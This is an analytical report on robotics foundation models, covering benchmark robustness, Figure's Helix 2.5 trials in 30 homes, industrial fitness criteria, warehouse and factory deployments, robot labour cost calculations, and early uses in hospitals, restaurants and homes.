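Zhou, Xu and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO, a version of the LIBERO benchmark that changes the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that scored above 90% on the original fell to 0% on LIBERO-PRO. Some still reached out and grasped when the researchers had replaced the target with an unrelated object, and made the same movements when the instruction was gibberish. In LIBERO-Plus, Fei, Wang and colleagues varied seven features of the scene, including lighting, camera angle and the robot's starting pose. Success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, and changes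 to camera angle and starting pose reduced it the most.

Those models are now at least a year old, and training on more varied scenes should help. But in November 2026 Kadam and Parsa still warned that some models with near-perfect scores fail after small changes. Memorised movements may be enough in a factory, which can bolt its camera in place and mark where each tray goes. Homes and shops can't keep everything in a fixed position, so a LIBERO score is poor evidence that a robot would work there.

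### Comparisons on real robots, and general-purpose models

RoboArena, which Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes memorising much harder because developers can't prepare for tasks that evaluators have yet to invent. Evaluators at seven academic institutions used the same type of robot arm but chose their own tasks and scenes. In each comparison, they ran two models without knowing which was which and recorded which did better. The first round included more than 600 comparisons of seven models. The resulting ranking doesn't measure how often the top model succeeds, so a buyer could still find that it fails too often to use.

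Companies might also use general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, instead of specialised robot models. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Use Across Diverse Tasks and Embodiments*, tested this with RobotWorld, a benchmark of 84 simulated tasks for robot arms, legged robots, cars and drones. The AI model receives camera images, sends commands and uses the results to try to correct its mistakes. The simulation pauses while the model generates its response, so slow responses don't hurt its performance.

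OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 16 tasks (19.0%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 13 (15.5%). The other three models completed one or two each, and all five failed on the same 63 tasks. Astra did better at jobs that need precise positioning, such as plugging in a charger, and Opus did better at jobs that need balance or timing, such as juggling with a drone. Each model had one attempt per task, so a gap of three tasks could easily be luck. Yang and colleagues ran the tests in early October 2026 and didn't include any VLAs, so the results don't show how far ahead these specialised models are.

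The failures are more informative than the ranking. Sometimes the arm reached the right position after it had lost the object. Other times the model stopped because it wrongly registered the task as complete. In a workplace, a robot that makes the second mistake won't try again or call for help, so someone else will have to discover the problem.

### Helix 2.5 in thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested a newer model, Helix 2.5, in real homes. Adcock (2026), the company's founder, said it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put the robots to work there without new training. Their three chores were tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels.

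Figure counted an attempt as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore without a person stepping in for safety, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article from the Chinese outlet Tencent Tech. In the tidying test, the robot had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys. A towel had to be fully folded and in the basket. To make the bed, the robot had to pull the pillows and the corners of the blanket up to the top third and leave everything flat. Figure used an AI model and human reviewers to check that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training data for these chores.

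Figure's robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, in a blind evaluation, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) on the Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿). The margin of error with that many trials is about five percentage points either way, and somewhat more because trials in the same home resemble each other. The result is much more reliable than most in this field, although Figure ran the test itself.

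For comparison, Figure trained a second model on the same chores but without Index, its large collection of data on human behaviour. This model succeeded in 9% of trials. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) saw progress in the results but also a substantial gap between demonstrations and dependable housework.

The jump from 9% to 56% is strong evidence that robots can learn from recordings of people, but weaker evidence that Figure's method beats others, because the comparison model started from random weights. Helix 02, like most VLAs, started from a vision-language model. A model of that kind, trained on the same chores, would have been harder to beat.

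Figure calls the result "zero-shot", meaning that the robots had no specific training on the homes or the objects. The company had, however, already adapted Helix 2.5 to each of the three chores with data from other places. The Chinese outlet GeekPark (极客公园) reported in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) that others in the industry deny the model can generalise at all. That seems too harsh, since the robots did cope with rooms and bedding that were new to them, but the trial doesn't show whether they could do a fourth chore.

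A 56% success rate on a long job may reflect similar skill to a 96% rate on a shorter one. If a robot has to put away 14 toys and succeeds with each one 96% of the time, it finishes the room in 0.96¹⁴, or 56%, of attempts. This is only an illustration, because Figure's average also covers two other chores. But it suggests that homes are difficult partly because the jobs are long, and that a small improvement in each step would greatly increase the overall success rate. At 99% per toy, the robot would finish the room 87% of the time.

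The robots can also be slow. In Figure's demonstration video, the robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). It also missed a toy, changed its angle and tried again without help.

### What a factory needs besides a high success rate

A robot can succeed often and still be unfit for a factory, for example because it reacts too slowly when a person walks past. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (March 2026), Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, researchers at Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, tried to assess whether models are fit for industrial use. They drew up 149 criteria in eleven areas and checked the published papers on 324 models against each one.

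That meant 48,276 decisions, too many for human experts, so the researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. For each decision, they gave it one paper and one criterion in a fresh session. They told it to answer no unless the paper clearly showed that the robot model, or the system around it, met the criterion.

To check the grading, an expert independently assessed three of the papers, making 447 decisions in total. GPT-5.1 agreed with 96.6% of them, but a grader that always answered no would have agreed with 93%, because the expert found only 31 criteria met. GPT-5.1 found 24 of those 31 and wrongly marked eight others as met. It did worst on the paper about π0, where the expert counted four criteria as met and GPT-5.1 counted three, and they agreed on only one. The grading is good enough to show broad patterns across hundreds of papers, but a single model's score could be far off.

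Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 met the most criteria, at 12%, and the next four models each met 11%. OpenVLA, whose tuned version scored 97.1% on LIBERO, met 7%. Most papers addressed adaptability, testing and training data, but very few addressed the areas that decide whether a factory can install a robot.

| Area | Papers that met at least one criterion | Among the 50 best |
|---|---|---|
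| Adaptability | 76% | 100% |
| Cost and integration with other equipment | 7% | 46% |
| Working with people | 5% | 34% |
| Reacting in real time | 5% | 32% |
| Safety and compliance | 3% | 22% |

Nearly every paper touched on consistent performance over time and in different settings, but only 12% met that criterion. About 81% touched on reacting to hazards in real time, but only one met that criterion.

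These scores describe what researchers wrote about rather than what robots can do. Researchers studying a new way for robots to learn from video have little reason to discuss emergency stops, which a company selling the finished robot can add. The scores also give every criterion equal weight. Even so, they show how much work remains to turn a good research model into a product. A rising success rate alone therefore won't make every factory a suitable customer.

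### Relying on a model that engineers cannot trace

ABI's more basic objection is that these models are unpredictable black boxes. Flow matching supports this because it starts from random numbers, so identical pictures can lead to different movements. Developers could use the same random numbers each time, but the pictures would still vary with the light and the position of the objects.

Variation in a robot's movements matters much more when the customer needs the same movement every time, not only the same result. In a laundry, it makes no difference which edge of a towel the robot lifts first. In welding, the path of the tool is part of the job, and near people an unexpected swing of the arm is dangerous even if the task succeeds.

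Engineers can read an ordinary robot program and work out what it will do, but a foundation model is a black box, so proving its reliability takes long testing. If a robot makes n attempts without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Proving a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure, which is slightly more than one shift on the picking line, or 250 hours for a five-minute household chore. Ten perfect attempts, a common number in research, can't rule out a failure rate of 25% at the same confidence level. The results also apply only to the conditions tested, and engineers may have to repeat the tests if they train the model further.

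A simple controller can block any command to move too fast or too far, regardless of why the model issued it. This directly addresses part of the black-box problem, though the case for it rests more on engineering logic than on measured results. Motion limits also can't make a robot more successful, because an arm that stays within them can still drop the part.

If the robot on the picking line noticed every missed pick and tried once more, with the same 96% chance of success, its failures would fall from 115 per shift to about five. If it noticed only nine misses in ten, about 16 would remain. These numbers are optimistic, because the second attempt would often fail for the same reason as the first. Kube and colleagues describe research on systems that spot failures, predict them or estimate how confident the robot should be. They conclude that these techniques exist but that developers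 have rarely combined them into a complete system. Detection can also go wrong, and the general-purpose models in RobotWorld sometimes mistook unfinished jobs for finished ones.

A remote operator can take over when a robot gets stuck, and the recording can help train the next version of the model. Kube and colleagues cite research in which such supervision improved both immediate reliability and later training. Whether remote help is worth the money depends on how often robots in commercial use call for help and how long each call takes. Figure's trial doesn't show this, because a safety intervention ended the attempt and counted as a failure. Of the four replies to ABI's objection, this one depends most on data from companies that already have robots at work.

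The argument that robots are improving quickly has the most data behind it. RECAP roughly halved failures on the hardest jobs, and Skild AI's newer model cut errors at the NVIDIA factory by more than three quarters. But both gains came from work on particular jobs, and progress elsewhere has been uneven. Kube and colleagues found no steady improvement over the years in any of the eleven areas they studied. According to ifanr, Helix 2.5 did as well in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had done in one place it had trained for, with half as much data on the chores. That is a large gain in flexibility, but the success rate stayed about the same.

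To raise its success rate from 96% to 99.9%, a robot has to halve its failure rate a little more than five times. At one halving a year, a robot that started at 96% in late 2026 would reach 99.9% in early 2032, leaving several years for sales to grow before ABI's forecast ends. At one halving every two years, it would reach 99.9% in 2037.

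## Factories and warehouses

ABI Research puts factories and warehouses first because it is easier there than in a hospital or a home to show that a robot works safely, repeats a job reliably and pays for itself. A warehouse manager can keep visitors away from the robot, give it the same job all day and count its mistakes. ABI Research also pointed out in its early 2026 note *Backflipping Robots* that both industries have established networks of firms that install and maintain robots. Anyone selling robots to restaurants or hospitals would have to build such a network first.

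But an orderly workplace suits ordinary programmed robots too, so the best opportunities for foundation models are jobs where the surroundings stay the same and the objects vary. Warehouses have many of these jobs, and in factories, people still do most of them by hand.

### The jobs at stake

ABI Research named machine tending and inspection as the main factory uses for robotics foundation models. A robot that tends a machine loads raw pieces into a computer-controlled mill or lathe and takes out the finished parts. An ordinary program can control the robot if the pieces arrive in a tray with fixed slots, but with a model the robot could also take them from a loose pile. In inspection, a robot controlled by a model could turn an irregular part until a camera has recorded every side.

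Assembly is harder because parts must fit together precisely and cables bend. Skild AI's post *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics* describes a project with Sumitomo Wiring Systems, which makes the bundles of cable that connect a car's electrical parts. Skild is working to automate steps that the industry had considered impossible to automate.

Warehouse work starts with unloading trucks, and Boston Dynamics has found customers for Stretch, a robot that does this job. Workers then store the goods, pick the items for each order, pack them into boxes or bags, and stack the boxes on pallets (palletizing). Picking needs the most flexibility, since one warehouse may stock thousands of different products. Palletizing is easier because boxes are rigid. ABI lists both picking and palletizing as common jobs for cobots that run on foundation models.

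ABI found that the models in these robots handle only specific goods in specific ways, and that customers still regularly run into situations missing from the training data. Start-ups that serve warehouses, such as Covariant, Dexterity, Nomagic and Plus One Robotics, often have to promise that a person will step in by remote control when a robot gets stuck.

### Old production lines and new ones

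In its July forecast, ABI ranked manufacturing ahead of warehousing in the near term, but it had favoured warehouses in a note from early 2026. In that note, ABI gave three reasons for its doubts about adding foundation models to existing factory robots.

Most programmed robots already do their jobs well, so a model would improve their efficiency only marginally. For example, a welding cell that runs at 95% of its maximum output can gain about 5% at most.

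Many factory jobs also lack training data, and even a well-trained model will meet rare situations, such as two parts stuck together. At one pick every ten seconds, a problem that occurs once in 10,000 picks will come up about once every three and a half eight-hour shifts. Skild AI says its robot took a week to cook its first egg and another two months to work reliably with different eggs and in different set-ups.

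The remaining obstacle is systems integrators, the firms that design and install robot cells. According to ABI, they don't want to manage such complex systems, which require niche product knowledge. Their reluctance is understandable, because an integrator can find the faulty line in a program it wrote but may have to wait for the developer to fix somebody else's model.

The robot makers Yaskawa, FANUC, ABB and KUKA long kept their technology closed to outsiders, but all four have now partnered with NVIDIA to improve their robot controllers. ABI attributes this change to competition from Chinese manufacturers, so the partnerships are better evidence of pressure on suppliers than of demand from factories.

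ABI's two positions are partly compatible. Its pessimism concerned retrofits, which put new AI into robots that a factory already owns. The $30 billion that ABI forecasts for manufacturing could come mainly from new production lines and from work that people do by hand. ABI made a similar distinction in late 2025, when it expected traditional robots to continue handling unchanging factory processes and forecast more growth in less automated fields, including semiconductor production and the life sciences. ABI did promise a "Multi-Billion-Dollar Retrofit Market" in the headline of that announcement, but the figure also covered simpler kinds of AI, such as machine vision, which can improve an old robot without a foundation model by using a camera to correct its programmed movements.

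A new production line removes only one of the three obstacles, though. It has no working program that a foundation model must outperform, but the data may still be missing and an integrator still has to install the robot. The change of front-runner also remains unexplained, and ABI gave fuller reasons for its earlier ranking. Manufacturing could start more slowly than warehousing and still be the larger market by 2036, but that would not make it the nearer opportunity.

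### Robots at work and on trial

Companies rarely publish the numbers needed to tell which industry is ahead. The table covers five of the best-known projects, and the number of robots now in use is unknown for four of them.

| Companies | Task | Robots | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Apptronik, Mercedes-Benz | Sorting metal brackets | Not disclosed | 96% success | Proof of concept |
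| Skild AI, Foxconn, NVIDIA | Assembling servers | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Deployment under way, payment terms not disclosed |
| GXO, Apptronik | Picking, packing, moving and sorting goods | Up to 1,000 planned | Expanded trials start in 2027 | Plan that depends on the trials |
| GXO, Agility Robotics | Moving plastic storage boxes | Not disclosed | More than 100,000 boxes moved | Paid work since June 2024 |
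| Amazon | Mostly moving shelves and carts | More than 1 million | Not comparable | Regular use in its own warehouses |

Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They took loose metal brackets from a bin in the order the line needed them and placed them in sorted containers. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), one AI model, Gemini Robotics ER, managed the sequence of steps, and another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and five-fingered hands.

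Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance improved considerably after only a few weeks of extra training and dropped only slightly when the robots moved to the real production lines, which is encouraging for anyone worried about the cost of teaching robots new jobs. However, 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, noted that Google had not disclosed the length of the task, the number of attempts or the pace of the line. The number of attempts greatly affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robots succeeded 48 times out of 50, their true success rate could plausibly be from 87% to 99%. With 960 successes out of 1,000, it would be between about 95% and 97%.

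Apptronik is also trying to fill the gaps in the training data. It has opened a 90,000-square-foot (about 8,400-square-metre) site in Austin, where its robots collect real-world data for its work with Google DeepMind, according to Abdullahi's *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* (2026).

In a project with Foxconn, Skild AI's model controls two-armed robots that assemble NVIDIA's Blackwell computer systems. The work requires high precision and changes with every product generation, which used to mean reprogramming every robot on the line. This is the strongest case for a foundation model in a factory, because each product change makes the old program less useful. Skild also reported 98.9% accuracy from an NVIDIA factory in Houston. That figure may come from the same project, but Skild did not name the site when it described the work with Foxconn.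 *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026) reports that Skild's software runs hundreds of factory machines in all. That is a small number for the robot industry, but it is evidence against the view that warehouses are clearly ahead of factories.

GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, has become one of the main testing grounds for humanoid robots. In November 2026 it signed an agreement to expand its trials of Apptronik's Apollo. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), the companies will test each job from 2027 against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. If the robots meet the targets, the first larger deployment will start in North America in late 2027, with up to 1,000 robots worldwide over four years.

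Even the full 1,000 would be a modest start for GXO, at about one robot per site. The company has more than 1,000 sites and about 150,000 employees. It is also buying simpler equipment, including self-driving pallet carriers, robot arms, sorting machines and wearable scanners, according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). Humanoids will have to compete with this equipment for the same money.

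GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, acknowledged on an earnings call that humanoids have not yet produced a clear return on investment, 商傳媒 reported. This matters for ABI's forecast because warehouses are supposed to be among the easiest places to prove a return. Kelleher still has reasons to continue. In an interview with Brady (2026), in *GXO CEO*, he described 25% staff turnover in warehouses and a shortage of workers. GXO was running pilots with five humanoid makers, including work in freezers at −32 degrees. Above all, Kelleher wants robots with better hands. He also wants a robot strong enough to unload a truck but dexterous enough to sort lipstick.

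Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit has the longest commercial record of the goods-handling robots in the table. GXO started testing it in late 2023 at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where it carries totes (plastic storage boxes) to conveyors. In June 2024 the companies signed a multiyear rental contract, which GXO described as the first formal commercial use of humanoid robots. GXO plans to add Digit at two more warehouses, in North Carolina and Tennessee, in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026).

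A customer that extends a contract after two years has presumably found the robot useful, which is better evidence than a demonstration. The amount of work is still small. GXO and Agility say Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes. If a person needs 20 seconds per tote, moving 100,000 would take about 556 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work. Agility also reports more than 65,000 operating hours for Digit across all its customers and programmes, equal to about 16 robots working two shifts a day for a year. Neither company has disclosed the rental fee or the expected savings.

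Amazon had more than a million robots by July 2025, according to *What is the real market size of the robotics market?*, a post on the market-research blog New Market Pitch that cites the company. Most of them carry shelves or carts across the warehouse floor, a predictable job that does not require a robotics foundation model. The size of the fleet shows how fast a warehouse operator will buy robots once they pay for themselves, but it is weak evidence of demand for models that handle varied goods. ABI Research counts Amazon among the companies still experimenting with such models. Amazon also builds robots for its own use, and if it builds its own foundation models too, outside developers will lose one of their largest potential customers.

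### What an hour of robot work costs

GXO has not published the figures behind Kelleher's remark, but a simple calculation shows what the return depends on. Every input is an assumption:

- The robot costs P = $100,000, including installation, and lasts L = 5 years.
- Software and upkeep cost S = $20,000 a year.
- The robot works h = 4,000 hours a year, or two eight-hour shifts on 250 days.
- It works at v = 60% of human speed.
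- One helper, who costs w = $30 an hour, looks after n = 5 robots.

The cost of as much work as a person does in an hour is then

cost = (P/(L·h) + S/h + w/n) / v

The purchase costs $20,000 a year. With $20,000 for software and upkeep, the robot costs $40,000 a year, or $10 for each hour it runs. At 60% of human speed, it needs an hour and 40 minutes to do one hour of human work, so that work costs $16.67. The helper adds $6 to each robot hour, which raises the cost of the same work to $16 ÷ 0.6, or $26.67.

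The $100,000 is between ABI's average price for a humanoid and the installed cost of a simple cobot, which includes a gripper, a stand and engineering work as well as the arm. New Market Pitch puts the yearly upkeep of industrial robots at 10% to 15% of the purchase price. At that rate, upkeep in this example would take $10,000 to $15,000 of the $20,000 and leave $5,000 to $10,000 for software.

Suppose a US warehouse worker costs an employer $25 to $30 an hour, including a wage of around $20, benefits and payroll taxes. The robot then saves $3.33 per hour of human work at $30 an hour and loses $1.67 at $25. It does 2,400 hours' worth of human work a year, which would cost $72,000 at $30 an hour. Subtracting $20,000 for software and upkeep and $24,000 for the helper leaves $28,000, so the robot pays for itself in about 3.6 years. At $25 an hour, only $16,000 is left and the payback takes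 more than six years, longer than the robot lasts.

The case for robots is much weaker where wages are low. In a country where the worker and the helper each cost $10 an hour, the robot's work would cost $20 an hour, twice as much as a person's. A global market for these models therefore depends heavily on rich countries, unless robots become far cheaper or better.

### Speed matters more than the price of the robot

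The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Worse case | Cost | Better case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with a person | 40% | $40.00 | 80% | $20.00 |
| Hours worked per year | 2,000 | $43.33 | 6,000 | $21.11 |
| Robots per helper | 2 | $41.67 | 8 | $22.92 |
| Installed price | $150,000 | $30.83 | $50,000 | $22.50 |
| Software and upkeep per year | $30,000 | $30.83 | $10,000 | $22.50 |

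Doubling a robot's speed halves the cost of each job, a larger effect than doubling or halving any other single input. Buyers would therefore gain more from faster robots than from the falling hardware prices that attract a lot of attention. At 60% of a person's speed, even a free robot would cost $18.33 per hour of human work, while the $100,000 robot would cost $16 if it worked as fast as a person.

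A slow robot on a factory line can be worse than the formula suggests. Skild AI uses the example of a line with ten stations, five run by robots and five by people, where the slowest station sets the pace for all ten. If each station has 60 seconds and one robot needs 100, the line produces 36 units an hour instead of 60, and the other nine stations wait. The factory could put two robots at that station if it has the space. A robot's slowness matters less in many warehouse jobs, because several robots can unload different trucks or fill orders side by side, and some of the work can wait for the night shift. This favours warehouses as long as robots remain slower than people.

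In this calculation, more reliable robots cost less because one helper can manage more of them. On the picking line with two-minute repairs, one helper could manage at most two robots at a 96% success rate and eight at 99%. That improvement would cut the cost from $41.67, well above a US worker's cost, to $22.92, which is below it. The calculation leaves out damaged goods and lost production, so the real benefit of reliability would be larger.

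Working hours help explain why ABI expects smaller manufacturers to adopt the models slowly. A workshop that runs one shift gets about 2,000 hours a year from a robot, at a cost of $43.33 per hour of human work. It may also own only one robot, so it can't spread the cost of a helper across several.

Retraining the robot when the product changes adds another cost. At the $50 an hour assumed earlier for demonstrations, teaching it one new job a year would raise the cost of an hour's work from $26.67 to $35 if the job takes 400 hours to teach, but by only 19 cents if it takes nine. Skild built S1 to learn from a single video partly because customers kept changing components, workstations and the order of assembly. A model that learns quickly would have the greatest advantage over a fixed program in factories like Foxconn's, where the product keeps changing.

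### Renting robots

Both of GXO's humanoid projects use robots as a service, in which the customer rents the robot for a periodic fee that includes software and upkeep. In the example above, the supplier would have to charge at least $40,000 a year, or about $3,333 a month, to cover its costs. Renting shifts some of the loss to the supplier if the robot performs poorly, but it doesn't make the work cheaper.

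A buyer who pays $100,000 for a robot must keep it working steadily for years to recover the money. Before then, a warehouse operator like GXO may lose the client whose goods the robot handles, and ABI warns that profit margins in the industry are very thin. The robot may also become outdated. Agility plans to release Digit 5 to general customers by the end of 2027, and GXO expects to switch its two new sites to it once it is available. Under a rental contract, the supplier can take back the older machines, although the terms of GXO's contract are not public.

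The supplier takes on much of this risk and pays for the robots long before the fees cover their cost, so it has a strong incentive to install them only where they will work well. Under a fixed monthly fee, the customer still loses money when a robot is slow or idle, but a fee per tote or per pick would shift that loss to the supplier. A supplier's willingness to offer such a price would be a good sign that it trusts its robots.

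At the minimum annual fee of $40,000 each, GXO's 1,000 planned Apollo robots would bring in $40 million a year, about 0.2% of the $21 billion ABI forecasts for warehousing in 2036.

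## Hospitals, restaurants, shops, homes and outdoor work

ABI Research forecasts an addressable market of $43 billion in hospitals, restaurants, shops and hotels in 2036, compared with $51 billion in factories and warehouses. The remaining $56 billion has no public breakdown but probably comes from defence, outdoor industries and the home. Robots already work in nearly all of these places, but many follow stored maps or fixed programs, and only those that run a foundation model are evidence for the forecast.

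### Why these places are harder

Robots in hospital corridors and kitchens work close to people, such as patients on crutches and cooks carrying hot pans. A robot has to slow down or stop each time someone comes near, which makes its work more expensive.

The objects are also softer and more varied than in most factories. ABI presents food and clothing as the great opportunity for these models, but Physical Intelligence says its partners ran into problems with both, including an inside-out garment and an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop. Homes are the extreme case. The Russian magazine Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) gives the examples of a cat asleep on a keyboard and cups that the owner moved to another cupboard the night before. Simulators reproduce this kind of disorder poorly, so developers have to collect much of their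 data in real homes.

Installation costs more per robot at small sites. The start-up Robot.com, which makes a humanoid for kitchens and warehouses, has about three robots per customer. It needs eight to twelve weeks to visit a site, choose the tasks, record training data and adapt the model. Some tasks take 50 hours of recordings, which would cost $2,500 at $50 an hour. Recordings for three such tasks would cost $7,500, spread over three robots rather than the hundreds in a large warehouse. A restaurant chain with the same kitchen in every branch could reuse most of that work, so chains will probably adopt these robots well before independent restaurants.

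These industries also have few specialist firms to install and service robots. Robot.com runs its own maintenance, remote operation and help desk, so it can grow only as fast as it can hire and train people. Physical Intelligence similarly says that surgery, construction and warehouse automation each take an entire company to tackle.

ABI Research expects robots to take on support work in hospitals and back-of-house work elsewhere first, which would keep most of them away from the public. They would still have to handle soft objects and work at small sites, and installers would still be in short supply.

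### Hospitals

For years, some hospitals have used wheeled carts such as Aethon's TUG for deliveries that a porter would otherwise make, such as taking a blood sample to the laboratory. The carts follow a stored map and steer around people. They don't need a robotics foundation model because staff load and unload them, so the carts never handle objects themselves.

Simple carts may already provide most of the savings. Suppose each delivery takes a worker ten minutes, eight for walking and two for loading and unloading. On 40 deliveries a day, a cart would save 320 minutes. A robot with arms and a foundation model could save the remaining 80 minutes, a fifth of the total. It could also do jobs that no cart can, such as restocking a supply cupboard. Still, a busy hospital robot is not necessarily evidence for ABI's $16 billion figure, because it may be a simple cart.

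The public evidence for hospital robots with arms is thin and mostly old. According to Segal's company profile *1X*, the robot maker 1X, then called Halodi, ran paid pilots of a wheeled humanoid named Eve at Sunnaas Hospital in Norway and at I-Mens, a Belgian organisation that cares for the elderly. Eve learned a base model from human demonstrations, and engineers could adjust it for particular jobs, an early version of today's approach. Halodi rented Eve to a security company for about 500,000 Norwegian kroner a year, or roughly $50,000. Segal reports no results from the hospital, and 1X has since turned from commercial pilots to the home.

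Robot.com also offers its humanoid to healthcare customers, but has not published measurements of how much staff time it saves in a hospital. ABI's other category, administrative work, is a puzzling source of robot sales because ordinary software can handle appointments and forms, although a robot could carry files or guide visitors.

### Restaurants and food preparation

Robot.com's R-noid has the clearest public record in food service. The San Francisco company, formerly Kiwibot, became known for small delivery robots on university campuses. R-noid is a wheeled humanoid with two seven-jointed arms and a reach of nearly two metres, according to The Next Web's *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids*. It runs a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, and FieldAI supplies the navigation.

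By June 2026 Robot.com had deployed nearly 40 R-noids commercially with about a dozen customers. At Harbor Links Golf Course in New York, one loads food into delivery robots and helps staff pack orders. The customers come from several industries, so fewer than 40 R-noids are in restaurants. Robot.com also reports 500 robots and more than 2.5 million completed tasks, but most of those robots are delivery robots, according to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). These figures are evidence that the company can keep a fleet running, but not that foundation models can do kitchen work.

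Robot.com expects R-noid to be about 70% autonomous when it first arrives at a site. If a remote operator has to control each robot for the other 30% of its working time, one operator can cover at most three robots. In the warehouse example, an hour's worth of human work cost $26.67 with a $30-an-hour helper for every five robots. With this much remote help, it would cost $31.67, more than a typical US warehouse worker. But a remote operator can live anywhere, while a warehouse helper has to be there to pick up the dropped box. An operator who costs $10 an hour would lower the cost to $21.67.

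Felipe Chavez, the company's chief executive, says the near-term aim is to prepare businesses for robots and relieve workers of repetitive tasks, with savings on labour to come later. R-noid's first customers may therefore have signed up without expecting an early return. For humanoids in general, The Next Web cites satisfaction rates as low as 23% in a survey of business deployments.

Two other food companies work with Physical Intelligence. CloudChef's robots cook in commercial kitchens, and Chef Robotics builds arms that portion ingredients into prepared meals. Physical Intelligence shows both companies' robots using its models but gives no figures for robots, meals or errors. Portioning is probably easier to automate than cooking, because the trays can arrive at a fixed spot and only the food varies. That makes it closer to factory work than to restaurant work, so ABI may well count such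 sales under manufacturing.

### Shops and hotels

Worldwide shipments of humanoid robots rose 45% to more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the analyst firm Counterpoint Research in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth. At first sight, this contradicts ABI's view that robots will come late to busy public places.

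Many of these robots are probably there to attract attention. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand were doing real work. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. A robot can dance or wave at visitors by repeating rehearsed movements, and a chatbot can handle the conversation, so it doesn't need a model that would let it fold a sheet or fill a shelf. Counterpoint's totals don't separate the robots by the software they run, so they don't show how many count towards the forecast.

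There is very little public evidence of shops or hotels paying for foundation-model robots to do the back-of-house work that ABI describes. Robot.com sells R-noid in "folder" and "host" versions that would suit hotels, but neither has a published record in hotels. Retailers have put more of their automation into warehouses. In October 2026 Aeon, Japan's largest retailer, opened a logistics hub with more than 90 robots that work three to four times as fast as people, HumanoidMegaHub reports. A forecaster could count that spending under retail or logistics, but counting it under both would inflate the total.

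### Laundry and remote help

Commercial laundry is a better test, because fixed programs can't fold clothes. Weave Robotics, another Physical Intelligence partner, folds laundry for businesses around the San Francisco Bay Area. In February 2026, Weave compared two versions of Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model, one of which had been trained on Weave's own recordings before fine-tuning. That version needed 50% fewer interventions by remote operators. It also missed two or more grasps in a row 42% less often per load, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026).

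The comparison is useful because it comes from commercial work and measures how much help the robots needed from people. It also suggests that a company with robots at work can improve the general model, which would favour developers that find customers early. But the percentages don't show how often people had to intervene at first. If interventions fell from four per load to two, an operator would still be busy with every load. One operator could look after many machines if the rate fell from one in ten loads to one in twenty.

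Ultra, a warehouse company, presented its results alongside Weave's. It recorded a full shift of π0.6 packing customer orders, with people stepping in when necessary. A full shift is much better evidence than a short clip, but both companies supplied their own results and have an interest in the model's success.

### Homes

The best-known home humanoid on sale is NEO, from 1X. It is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, and its low weight makes it less dangerous around children and pets. A customer can buy one for $20,000 or rent one for $499 a month. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), customers booked 10,000 in the first five days after orders opened in October 2025, as many as the company planned to make in a year.

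Those bookings show strong interest, but they are weaker evidence than sales. Computerra reports a deposit of $200. If every customer paid that, the deposits total $2 million, while 10,000 robots would cost $200 million at full price. Many of these customers have yet to see what the robot can do without help.

In April 2026, 1X was giving priority to its own employees, who would test NEO at home, and promised the first customer deliveries before the end of the year. In early November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described the robot as upcoming. One 1X employee had kept a defective NEO head above some books and asked it to choose films on the television. Koetsier suggests that the head might prove as useful as the hands, since laundry and fetching drinks are still very hard for robots. However, a head that only talks would be hard to sell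 for $20,000, and it doesn't need a robotics foundation model.

NEO does have one, Redwood, which Segal describes as a model with 160 million parameters that runs on the robot's own computer and controls its arms and legs together. It is much smaller than π0, which has more than 3 billion. According to The Robot Report, NEO should open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. For chores it hasn't been trained to do, the owner can book a 1X employee to control it remotely, and the recording then helps train the model. OODA Loop points out that 1X has not specified which functions will work entirely without human help.

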